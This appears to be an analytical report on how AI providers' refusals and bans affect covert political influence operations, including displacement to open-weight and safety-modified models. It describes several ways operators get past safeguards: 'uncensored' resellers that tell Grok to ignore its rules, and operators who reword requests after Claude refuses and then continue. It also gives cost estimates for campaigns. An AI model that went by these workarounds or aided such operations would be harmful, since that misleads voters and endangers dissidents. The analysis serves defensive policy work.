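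The restriction now adds only $2,000 to the operator's cost, and the operator keeps 98 percent of the saving. This is an 80 percent increase, larger in percentage terms than before, because the starting cost is lower. Small operators still face the setup cost, but the private model now becomes cheaper than human writers at about 2,050 posts instead of 3,000. Automation therefore weakens the restriction most against large operators, who can spread the setup cost over many posts.

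Automated reviewers can also miss a refusal message or a post that contradicts its fake author's biography, and one such mistake may expose the whole network of accounts. An operator who cares about secrecy may therefore keep paying people to check posts.

Some researchers expect the remaining human work to shrink further. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that can coordinate a campaign on their own, infiltrate communities and create a false impression of agreement. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Africa, finds that the necessary components are emerging but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. Many operations, including the Chinese one with hundreds of staff that the Takaichi user described, still employ people, so the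 version of the example with human reviewers may describe them more accurately.

### Banning an operator or watching one

A provider can read what operators type into its model, which is sometimes more useful than stopping them. The reports that the Takaichi user pasted into ChatGPT described over 100 tactics, including spreading a fake obituary of a living dissident and creating Bluesky accounts in other dissidents' names. The reports also named hashtags, which OpenAI's investigators used to find posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. None of those posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so without the user's reports the company would have had little reason to look for them.

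Operators' use of ChatGPT also led to other investigations. OpenAI's inquiry into the Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered the institute's website, its index of national sovereignty and its efforts to hide its Russian origins. The Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and those updates provided information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia, according to NPR.

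A ban stops the provider from seeing what an operator does, unless the operator returns under an account the provider recognizes. Strict refusals can have the same effect if they lead the operator to use a private model for everything. If the operator then does more harm unobserved than it would have done under observation, the restriction has made things worse.

But a provider that keeps serving an operator also keeps helping it. Antoniuk notes that the people behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents as well as to write internal reports. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that it was the first operation at that level that OpenAI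 had disrupted. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another case, in which users who were probably in China had ChatGPT write social media posts for a covert campaign against new data centers in the United States. If a provider let such users continue for another month in order to watch them, they could use its model to write more posts.

Even editing a status report helps the operation, because a better report may persuade a superior that the campaign is working and deserves more staff. The provider also can't know in advance whether it will learn anything useful, and the delay harms the dissidents whom the operation harasses.

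How much help the provider gives depends on what the operator could do without it. In the example with human reviewers, letting a large operator stay saves it about $9,900 on 100,000 posts, because a private model could do the same job for slightly more money. Letting the volunteer stay makes possible a campaign that might otherwise never happen. This suggests that providers should ban small operators quickly and consider observing large ones for a time, since large ones are more likely to have staff, plans and other accounts worth discovering. The calculation applies only to cheap posts, because a single convincing forgery can do serious harm, and a provider should not help make one to see where it goes.

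Providers can also combine the two approaches. They can refuse to plan campaigns or produce material for them, briefly tolerate less harmful requests such as translating or summarizing, and close the accounts once investigators understand the operation. The Takaichi case went roughly this way, although nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the company planned it that way.

Observation is useful only if someone acts on it. A social media platform can remove fake accounts, and a government can warn the people an operation is targeting, but only if the provider shares its findings. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI passed on information about Dark Clark and the Iranian operation it exposed at the same time to the relevant authorities. It also published its findings, which lets journalists and researchers look for more. However, operators who learn from the published findings that OpenAI has been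 reading their status reports may write the next ones on a private model.

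## How capable and available the unrestricted models are

A ban moves misuse elsewhere only if the user can find another model that is good enough for the job. In late 2026, a user refused or banned by one provider has five main options. One is a safety-modified model, an open-weight model that third parties have altered so that it seldom refuses.

| Option | Who can still refuse or ban the user | Main drawback for a covert operator |
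|---|---|---|
| Another large provider with looser rules | The new provider | It also forbids deception |
| A partisan chatbot | The company that runs it | It may argue for only one side |
| A service that rents out an "uncensored" model | The service, and any AI provider behind it | The seller can read the requests |
| An open-weight model as released | Nobody, if it runs privately | It still refuses some requests |
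| A safety-modified model | Nobody, if it runs privately | The operator has to set it up |

Switching to another large provider takes the least effort, and an operator who only needs political arguments may not have to switch at all. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes conversations from August 2025 in which models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI argued with Americans about immigration and the minimum wage. No model refused in any conversation. Arguing about a policy isn't misuse, so the safeguards hadn't failed, but an operator could post the same arguments under an invented citizen's name.

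### Models that anyone can download

The most detailed survey of safety-modified models is Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for words such as "uncensored", and by September 9, 2025 had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Most of the repositories hold a single model, and together they made up less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the site at the time. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models built for interactive fiction.

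Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified open-weight ones. Nearly all the prompts were direct requests that didn't try to trick the model, on subjects that included election disinformation, fraud and crime. The unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent of the prompts on average and the modified models with 80.0 percent, counting partial answers as compliance. GPT-5 classified the answers, and in a sample of 300 its classifications almost always matched Sokhansanj's on whether the model had complied. Model size made no consistent difference to compliance, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion.

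The 80 percent figure covers many kinds of harm, so the rate for political requests alone could be higher or lower. It also measures only whether a model answers, not how good the answer is. Only about 3 percent of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, but a model can comply with a request for a persuasive post and write a dull one. The Russian network CopyCop had trouble with the modified models it used.

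Many operators may not need a modified model. The unmodified models complied with 30 percent of the misinformation prompts related to European Union rules, even though nothing in the prompts disguised their purpose. When a model on a private computer refuses, the user can reword the request as often as they like without risking the loss of an account.

People had downloaded the models in the survey at least 43.1 million times, compared with 38.4 million times for a single popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, because the same person may download it again for each new machine. Five accounts supplied 60.6 percent of the tracked downloads, and 20 supplied 85.8 percent. Hugging Face could therefore disrupt most of the supply, at least for a while, by removing a few accounts, but copies that people had already downloaded would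 keep working, and others could upload them again.

The supply of unrestricted models has grown since the survey. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. New software has also made the alteration much easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said a laptop that costs about $400 is now enough. The developer of one such program is preparing to keep it available if websites like Hugging Face remove the altered models.

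Cheaper equipment matters most to small operators. In the earlier example with human reviewers, setting up a private model cost $2,000, and the model became cheaper than human writers at about 3,000 posts. If a $400 laptop could do the same work, the break-even point would fall to about 600 posts. But a laptop can run only small models, and if fewer of their posts are usable, the break-even point rises.

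### Renting a chatbot that doesn't refuse

Ordinary hosting companies offer few uncensored models to users who can't or don't want to run one themselves. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Criminal sellers have met some of the remaining demand, but their products are not always what the sellers claim.

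SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals for up to $99 a month. Researchers at the security firm ThreatDown found that the site's code named xAI's Grok as its main model, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4 when they asked. These findings contradicted the sellers' denial that it was another company's model with the safeguards bypassed. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude, but the researchers could not establish how the sellers had obtained access to it.

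Cato Networks, another security firm, had examined two similar chatbots the year before, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. One passed its customers' requests to xAI's Grok, along with instructions to ignore Grok's rules. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks said that xAI could in theory recognize the added instructions and cut off the seller's access, though the seller might then find a way back. Mistral cannot cut off a seller that runs Mixtral on its own machines.

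These services are aimed at cybercriminals, and neither report describes a customer who used one for politics. But they could make displacement look more complete than it is. Suppose ChatGPT refuses a user, who then subscribes to an "uncensored" chatbot that secretly runs on Grok. The user's requests now go to the servers of xAI, since renamed SpaceXSI, even though the user seems to have escaped all AI providers. The company could close the seller's account and cut off every customer who depends on it, but as with any reseller, it may not be able to identify the individual user.

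Partisan chatbots are more likely to attract frustrated voters than covert operators, because a firm with clients in several countries needs a model that will argue for any of them. An openly partisan chatbot may also be worse at persuading opponents. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. When people first read that the model was biased against their party, the conversation corrected their belief by 28 percent less. But most of the effect remained, and an operator who copies a partisan chatbot's words into a fake account can hide their source.

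### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The newest estimate of the gap is slightly smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

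The gap is wider on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity tasks as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare a model for public test questions. If so, the private tests better indicate how a model would handle an operator's own work.

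These estimates describe the best open-weight models, the largest of which need more powerful hardware than most people own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best closed models from up to a year earlier. The most common safety-modified model in Sokhansanj's survey had only about 8 billion parameters. An influence firm that can rent powerful servers may therefore be a few months behind the best closed models, while a volunteer with a laptop is probably at least a year behind.

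### What the persuasion experiments found

A model that trails by several months on mathematics or programming may be almost as good at changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) is the largest test of this, covering 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

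Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added only about 1.6 points. By Epoch AI's estimates, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 used a little less than a tenth of the computing power of GPT-5, so this difference alone would make it less than two points less persuasive. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. The later stages of training can matter more than computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison.

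Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also made a small model more persuasive. On its own, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, shifted people's views by about 6 points. When a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the effect rose to about 9 points, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

An operator would have trouble copying this. The model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 persuasive conversations. An operator using the same method would depend on a provider that could close the account, and would need tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions had been measured before and after. An open-weight model might be able to choose the replies instead, but the experiment didn't test that.

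Closed models also kept improving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested leading closed models against human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table combines results from both studies.

| Persuader | Average change in attitude, in points | Study |
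|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 6 | 2025 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 2026 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a second model choosing replies | about 9 | 2025 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | 2025 |
| Leading closed models | 13.9 | 2026 |

The studies used different issues, instructions and control groups, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, a small open-weight model appears to be about as persuasive as a professional canvasser, and with extra work it comes close to an elite debater. The leading closed models are several points ahead of both.

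Much of that lead depends on long conversations. The closed models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching. An operator who posts 50-word comments can't use the closed models' main advantage.

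The experiments also suggest that a dishonest operator doesn't need an especially accurate model. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing false claims.

Another 2026 study supports the finding that AI can be more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. Chen and colleagues tested seven closed models on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. Telling a model to focus on information was the most effective strategy in the 2025 study, but it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in this study.

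Chen and colleagues also provide a rough idea of what an operator would lose by switching providers. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 18.8. An operator who moved from Claude to Grok would lose about a sixth of the effect, though that difference may be partly chance, and would still do better than the video.

Views on policy are easier to shift than support for a candidate. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe a *Nature* experiment by Lin and colleagues with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Talking to a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved people's preference toward that candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai note that the shift is larger than political advertising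 usually achieves. However, a 2-point shift doesn't mean that 2 percent of voters changed sides.

These participants had agreed to take part in a study. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters are likely to spend that long arguing with a stranger's chatbot. The effect also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. If the best models' lead shrinks in the same way, an operator loses little in the long run by using a weaker one.

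### Which tasks still need a frontier model

Operators need only an adequate model for short comments, translation and rewriting. The Stop News operators were already using ChatGPT in 2024. On Epoch AI's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129. Two open-weight models score higher: gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 141, and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 152. The index doesn't directly measure translation or comment writing, but an open-weight model that scores well above GPT-4o overall can probably do the same routine work. In Olejnik's experiment, even small models on ordinary equipment could maintain a political persona in Reddit replies.

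The four-month gap between closed and open-weight models can still protect an election from new abilities if the timing is right. Suppose that in August a closed model gains an ability useful for influence operations, and its provider blocks political misuse of it. Open-weight models would catch up around December, after a November vote. If the closed model gained the ability in January, operators would have an alternative by May, before the vote.

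The gap may matter for tasks such as planning and running a whole campaign without constant human direction. In April 2026, Anthropic's best models, tested without safeguards, could complete more than half of the company's test tasks of this kind. Open-weight models would have reached the same level in August if they lag by four months, or in November if they lag by seven. If the private tests are a better guide, open-weight models would reach it between December 2026 and February 2027.

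Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports the shorter estimate for long tasks in general. It found that open-weight models match the task lengths of closed models about 4.4 months later. This evidence is indirect, because running an influence campaign also involves managing accounts and reacting to what real people write. Anthropic expected even its own models to need human direction, so an open-weight model that matched them could not replace an operator's staff.

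Realistic video is harder to assess. The index and the persuasion experiments cover models that write text, and Sokhansanj left image and video generators out of the survey. He notes that many image generators are much smaller than language models and so easier to run and alter at home, but that their quality is limited. The Stop News operators apparently used other companies' models for video, which suggests that at least one operation preferred a commercial tool. If the best video generators remain on providers' servers, restrictions could make it harder to produce a convincing fake video even after they have stopped making much difference to short written posts.

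## What decides whether AI-made political content is seen

An operator who has a convincing fake video still has to get people to watch it. That requires distribution, such as through accounts with many followers, paid advertisements, or editors who accept the video as news. AI providers' restrictions mainly affect the production of such material. If operators can already make more than anyone will look at, a restriction mostly removes posts that few people would have seen. If the operators then make the same posts with another model, that move also does little harm.

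Ben Nimmo of OpenAI made a similar argument in May 2024, when the company described five covert influence operations that had used its models. He said AI could increase their output and improve their translations but didn't solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI saw no sign that its models had meaningfully increased the audience of any of the five operations.

### One prompt, six accounts

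The clearest example is Fish Food, OpenAI's name for an operation by the Russian network Rybar. A user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets.

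This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the tweets differed in wording and the larger account may have posted the best one. That account had over 700 times as many followers as the smallest account, but its tweet got over 2,600 times as many views, so something besides follower count probably affected views. Because ChatGPT wrote all the tweets, the comparison can't show whether a person would have written more popular ones.

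Refusing this prompt would still have achieved little, because a person could have written seven tweets for about $3, at Musser's average cost of $0.44 per post, and the account would have had the same 600,000 followers.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo published the Breakout Scale with the Brookings Institution in 2020. The table shows what each category means.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Operation that OpenAI placed there |
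|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Campaign against US data centers, probably Chinese |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | Iranian social media comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (low end), Fish Food (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream news outlets carry its material | Iranian articles under fake bylines |
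| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or includes a call for violence | None so far |

Raters have to use some judgment. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI as rating the data center campaign Category 1, but the campaign's posts appeared on both X and Facebook, which seems closer to Category 2.

The categories record the furthest point an operation reached, so a higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a network that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI put the network at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of its articles. Fish Food stayed in Category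 3, although one of its tweets may have had more viewers than everything the Rudnev network published.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works well for operations that try to go viral but less well for others. Chinese operators, for example, told ChatGPT about a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. Such a site can frighten the people it names even if hardly anyone else reads it. For operations like this, a low rating is a poor guide to the harm, and producing the content may matter more than distributing it.

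A rating also covers the whole operation, including what the operators did without AI. This matters most for Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America.

### How Dark Clark reached Category 5

The rating depends on a chain of events in which ChatGPT apparently played only a small part. The operators say they posed as Lima's education authority in May 2026 and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during World War II. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event. After a Polish outlet also covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera, according to NPR.

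The operators needed a fake email address and a good sense of what would anger people in Poland. Schools, journalists and a politician then drew public attention to the content. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI confirmed the news stories existed but cautioned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The operators of a Russian influence operation mostly used ChatGPT for internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Their fake research center paid salaries to its unwitting staff and published more than 60 articles, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026).

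ChatGPT did help with some of the forgeries. Antoniuk reports that the operators had it write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of this material circulated online. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026) describes a fake recording that the group released during protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

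A refusal might have slowed the operators' work on such a forgery. But a script for a short recording is only a few sentences long, and people who can run a research center in a foreign country can presumably write one themselves. The protests probably drew more attention to the recording than its wording did.

### When better writing wins a larger audience

The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time, Bogus Bylines, depended much more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran war and to write emails pitching them to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 articles under the invented names. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

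The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. As with Fish Food, text from the same model spread very differently depending on where it appeared.

In this case, however, the quality of the text probably affected where it appeared. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. Editors judge unknown writers partly by their writing, so improving the text can also improve its distribution.

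One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American news site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the others. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions, according to CyberScoop. An outlet's Facebook following is a poor measure of how many people read one article on its website.

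A restriction could help against an operation like this, because it would take away the writing that gets the articles published. But displacement would also do more harm than with Fish Food, because open-weight models can polish English too, and operators who switched to them could probably keep getting published.

Other operators pay for space. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that a Chinese operation placed articles critical of the United States on Latin American news sites, sometimes as sponsored content. The Rybar-linked user planned to offer clients services including paid publications in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify messages. An outlet that accepts payment may care less about writing quality, so losing access to a model would matter less to an operator with money for placements.

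OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It reports that operations that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the result is partly built into the measure, because any operation that gets into mainstream media qualifies for Category 4, even if hardly anyone reads the article.

### More content without many more readers

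The International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank, was an elaborate front that attracted few readers. It listed experts who had died before it was founded, and at least one living academic who did not know the website was using her name, according to Fortune (2026). Its operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute on five platforms. Most of the posts got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. Telegram channels linked to the operation did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

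OpenAI considers the institute the operators built more important than the audience it has reached so far, because they could expand the institute later. If it gains a reputation or buys advertising, posts written by any model could send people to it.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found the same weakness in a wider set of Russian, Chinese and pro-Indian campaigns, which they reviewed in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika. They concluded that AI had helped the campaigns produce more content faster, but that quality stayed low. The material included fake news presenters whose lips didn't match their words, and articles that still contained the operator's instructions to the model. Judging by visible engagement, few real people paid attention.

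The Russian network CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its posts received minimal engagement, but the French agency that monitors foreign interference reported that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Likes and shares on an operation's own posts can miss copies that other people spread.

The other is Shadow Play, a pro-Chinese network of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI-generated voices and thumbnails. Its channels accumulated 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. If those viewers were real, the network had built a new audience through mass production. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy doubt that they were, because the videos did not attract matching organic engagement. Operators can buy views and subscribers, but real people may also watch a whole video without liking it or commenting.

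The report's sample also favors clumsy operations, because investigators can easily spot an article that begins with a chatbot's instructions but may miss a competent operation. The report is therefore better evidence that AI-made content often fails to find an audience than that it always fails.

### What elections add

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined how much AI had helped people deceive voters in 2024. They reviewed every case in a WIRED collection of AI-made political content from that year's elections around the world and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. Half of the uses weren't deceptive, and the deceptive content would have been cheap to make anyway. They argue for paying more attention to the demand for misinformation than to its supply.

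If they are right, a refusal often stops someone from using AI but doesn't stop the deception. The large refusal counts that companies reported that year may therefore not show how much deception was prevented. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of US politicians in the month before the 2024 presidential election, and that Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests. One persistent person may account for many of these requests. Some people presumably wanted a harmless joke, and others could have edited an existing photograph instead.

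But being able to replace one fake image cheaply without AI doesn't mean that thousands could be replaced that way, and the collection contains only cases that somebody noticed. Brookings argues that there is too little data to conclude that AI didn't matter in 2024, just as there was little evidence for the alarming predictions before the vote. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that the known fakes rarely depended on AI.

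Some AI content in the 2026 US midterm campaign was openly partisan. In June, Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with Trump, said it was paying a six-figure sum to show Texans a video in which an AI-generated James Talarico, a Democratic politician, sings a parody of "My Favorite Things". Because the group paid for distribution, the ad would reach viewers even if nobody shared it.

AI-generated videos helped make Spencer Pratt a prominent candidate in California. Fans made many of the videos and Pratt shared some, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The entertaining content seems to have brought him new attention, although it isn't clear how many viewers were local voters.

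FiftyPlusOne does not identify the tools behind these videos, so it is unclear whether anyone had to get around a provider's restrictions. At least 29 states have laws on AI in campaign advertising, but most of these states only require labels on certain manipulated ads. Campaign consultants also seem to value AI more for work other than creating content. In a 2026 survey by their professional association, 59 percent said they used AI at least weekly, but only 15 percent considered content creation a valuable use.

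Wide distribution doesn't guarantee persuasion either. Researchers at the association's foundation added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos and found that voters trusted the labeled videos less and were less receptive to their messages. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, to avoid legal trouble and reputational damage. It also argues that social context determines whether content catches on, and disputes the idea that quality, cost and distribution are the main limits on deepfakes.

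By contrast, the known covert operations from the midterm period, the probably Chinese campaign against data centers and the Iranian commenters, hid who was behind them. Both used ChatGPT. The data center campaign stayed in Category 1. The Iranians wrote mostly about the war and only partly about American politics. All this evidence predates the November 3 vote, so it cannot show how much covert AI content voters saw in the final weeks.

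If distribution matters most, social media companies can do more about deceptive election content than AI providers can. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The American Prospect (2026) that platforms should renew the election commitments they made in 2024.

### Can AI make up for a missing audience?

An operator could in principle make up for limited distribution by producing many cheap posts. If each post got 57 views, it would take about 2,600 posts to match the 150,000 views of the most popular Fish Food tweet. At the invented prices used earlier, with a person reviewing each post, they would cost about $690 with the provider's model and $900 with a private one, plus setup. Human writers would charge about $2,600. If software reviewed the posts, they would cost less than $70 with either model.

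Posting 2,600 times from one small account would mostly reach the same people repeatedly. Reaching 150,000 different people would take many accounts, and platforms can remove them, as they did in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. The Rudnev network's instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day, but the network still got very little engagement.

AI can also help run the accounts. OpenAI says the operators of the data center campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Refusing to write that code would restrict distribution as well as production. The campaign had almost no impact even with this help, but better automation could make large networks of accounts cheaper to maintain.

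Personalization might make each view more effective, but a personalized message still has to reach the person it was written for. Leaked documents describe a Chinese company, GoLaxy, that claims to use AI to collect data on people, build profiles of them and write messages to suit them. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had not yet seen compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale campaign of this kind.

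The strongest case that production affects whether content is seen concerns AI personas that hold conversations. The groups of AI agents that Schroeder and colleagues warn about could win a community's trust by talking to its members. A persona that makes friends builds its own audience, and the persuasion experiments suggest that the best models have the largest advantage in long conversations. The Burke operators tried a simple version by having ChatGPT reply to real Substack users and ask them to follow the institute. This attracted few subscribers, but short replies that ask for a follow are a weak test of what a longer conversation could do.

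In the Cambodian romance scam, production and distribution worked together. The operators aimed advertisements at men interested in golf and yachts, and staff using ChatGPT helped continue the conversations that the chatbot began. Based on their own records, the operators appear to have dealt with hundreds of people at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this. The advertisements appear to have been a key source of engagement, so even this operation had to pay for an audience.

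Once the conversations began, however, the operators needed a model that could reply in Indonesian at any hour. A person can write seven tweets in half an hour, but keeping up hundreds of conversations takes a large staff. A political operation built the same way would therefore depend on its model much more than Fish Food did.

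## What refused and banned operators did next

At least one covert political operation has relied heavily on AI. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes about 150 fake accounts on X and Facebook, many of which praised Azerbaijan or its government. The operators used OpenAI's models to invent personas, analyze other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. OpenAI banned the operators in early June 2024, and the accounts it had identified stopped posting. They didn't post during the elections in the European Union, Britain and France, but some resumed in late August.

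This is the best evidence that a ban can reduce an operation's output, at least for a while. The accounts stopped posting right after the ban, and some later resumed, so the platforms hadn't removed them all. However, OpenAI had also shared information with other companies, and the operation looked commercial, so a client may have stopped paying. The pause also made little difference to voters, since the largest account OpenAI found on X had 222 followers and posts there typically drew fewer than ten reactions.

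A few of the posts after the break looked AI-written, but they didn't come from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) described a commercial operation with over 100 accounts, also on X and Facebook. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided whether each account should like, share or ignore a particular post. The accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real users, although nothing they posted went viral.

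In October 2025, OpenAI linked the operator behind A2Z to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year, probably this one. OpenAI called it a striking example of such actors moving between models, while Axios took it to mean that the operator was using both companies' tools. It isn't known when the operator started using Claude. If it was already doing so in June 2024, the ban removed only one of its two tools, though the long silence suggests that it had no replacement ready for those accounts. Either way, within a year of the ban the operator was apparently running a network of similar size with another provider's model.

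### Refusals that did not end the work

ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese user who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi, but the user was banned only later. The plan it refused to work on had six parts. At the end of October, the user returned with a status report covering five of them: negative comments, immigration, living conditions, alleged far-right links and American tariffs. The report left out only the part about Inner Mongolia, so it almost certainly described the same plan.

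It is much less clear what the operators used in place of ChatGPT. The user claimed that the province's teams had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI does not connect either model to the posts about Takaichi. An account on the art site Pixiv labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The operators could have written many of the other posts by hand.

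The campaign's hashtag is a small hint that its quality suffered. The original, which meant "right-wing symbiont", was awkward Japanese, and in November accounts began using a more natural version. ChatGPT might have caught the mistake earlier, but better Japanese probably wouldn't have saved the campaign. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular image on Pixiv had 108. The unit's other work did poorly too. By the user's count, fewer than 150 of its more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received more than 300 shares or comments.

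Other operators responded to refusals by changing their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections and links it to a technology company in Istanbul. The operator used Claude to build tools that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Claude refused several requests, including after it identified an invented dossier as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept working toward the same capability.

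A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station. The operator asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to a version based on anonymous sources. The operator also had Claude help score the station's staff. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the categories neutral names and continued.

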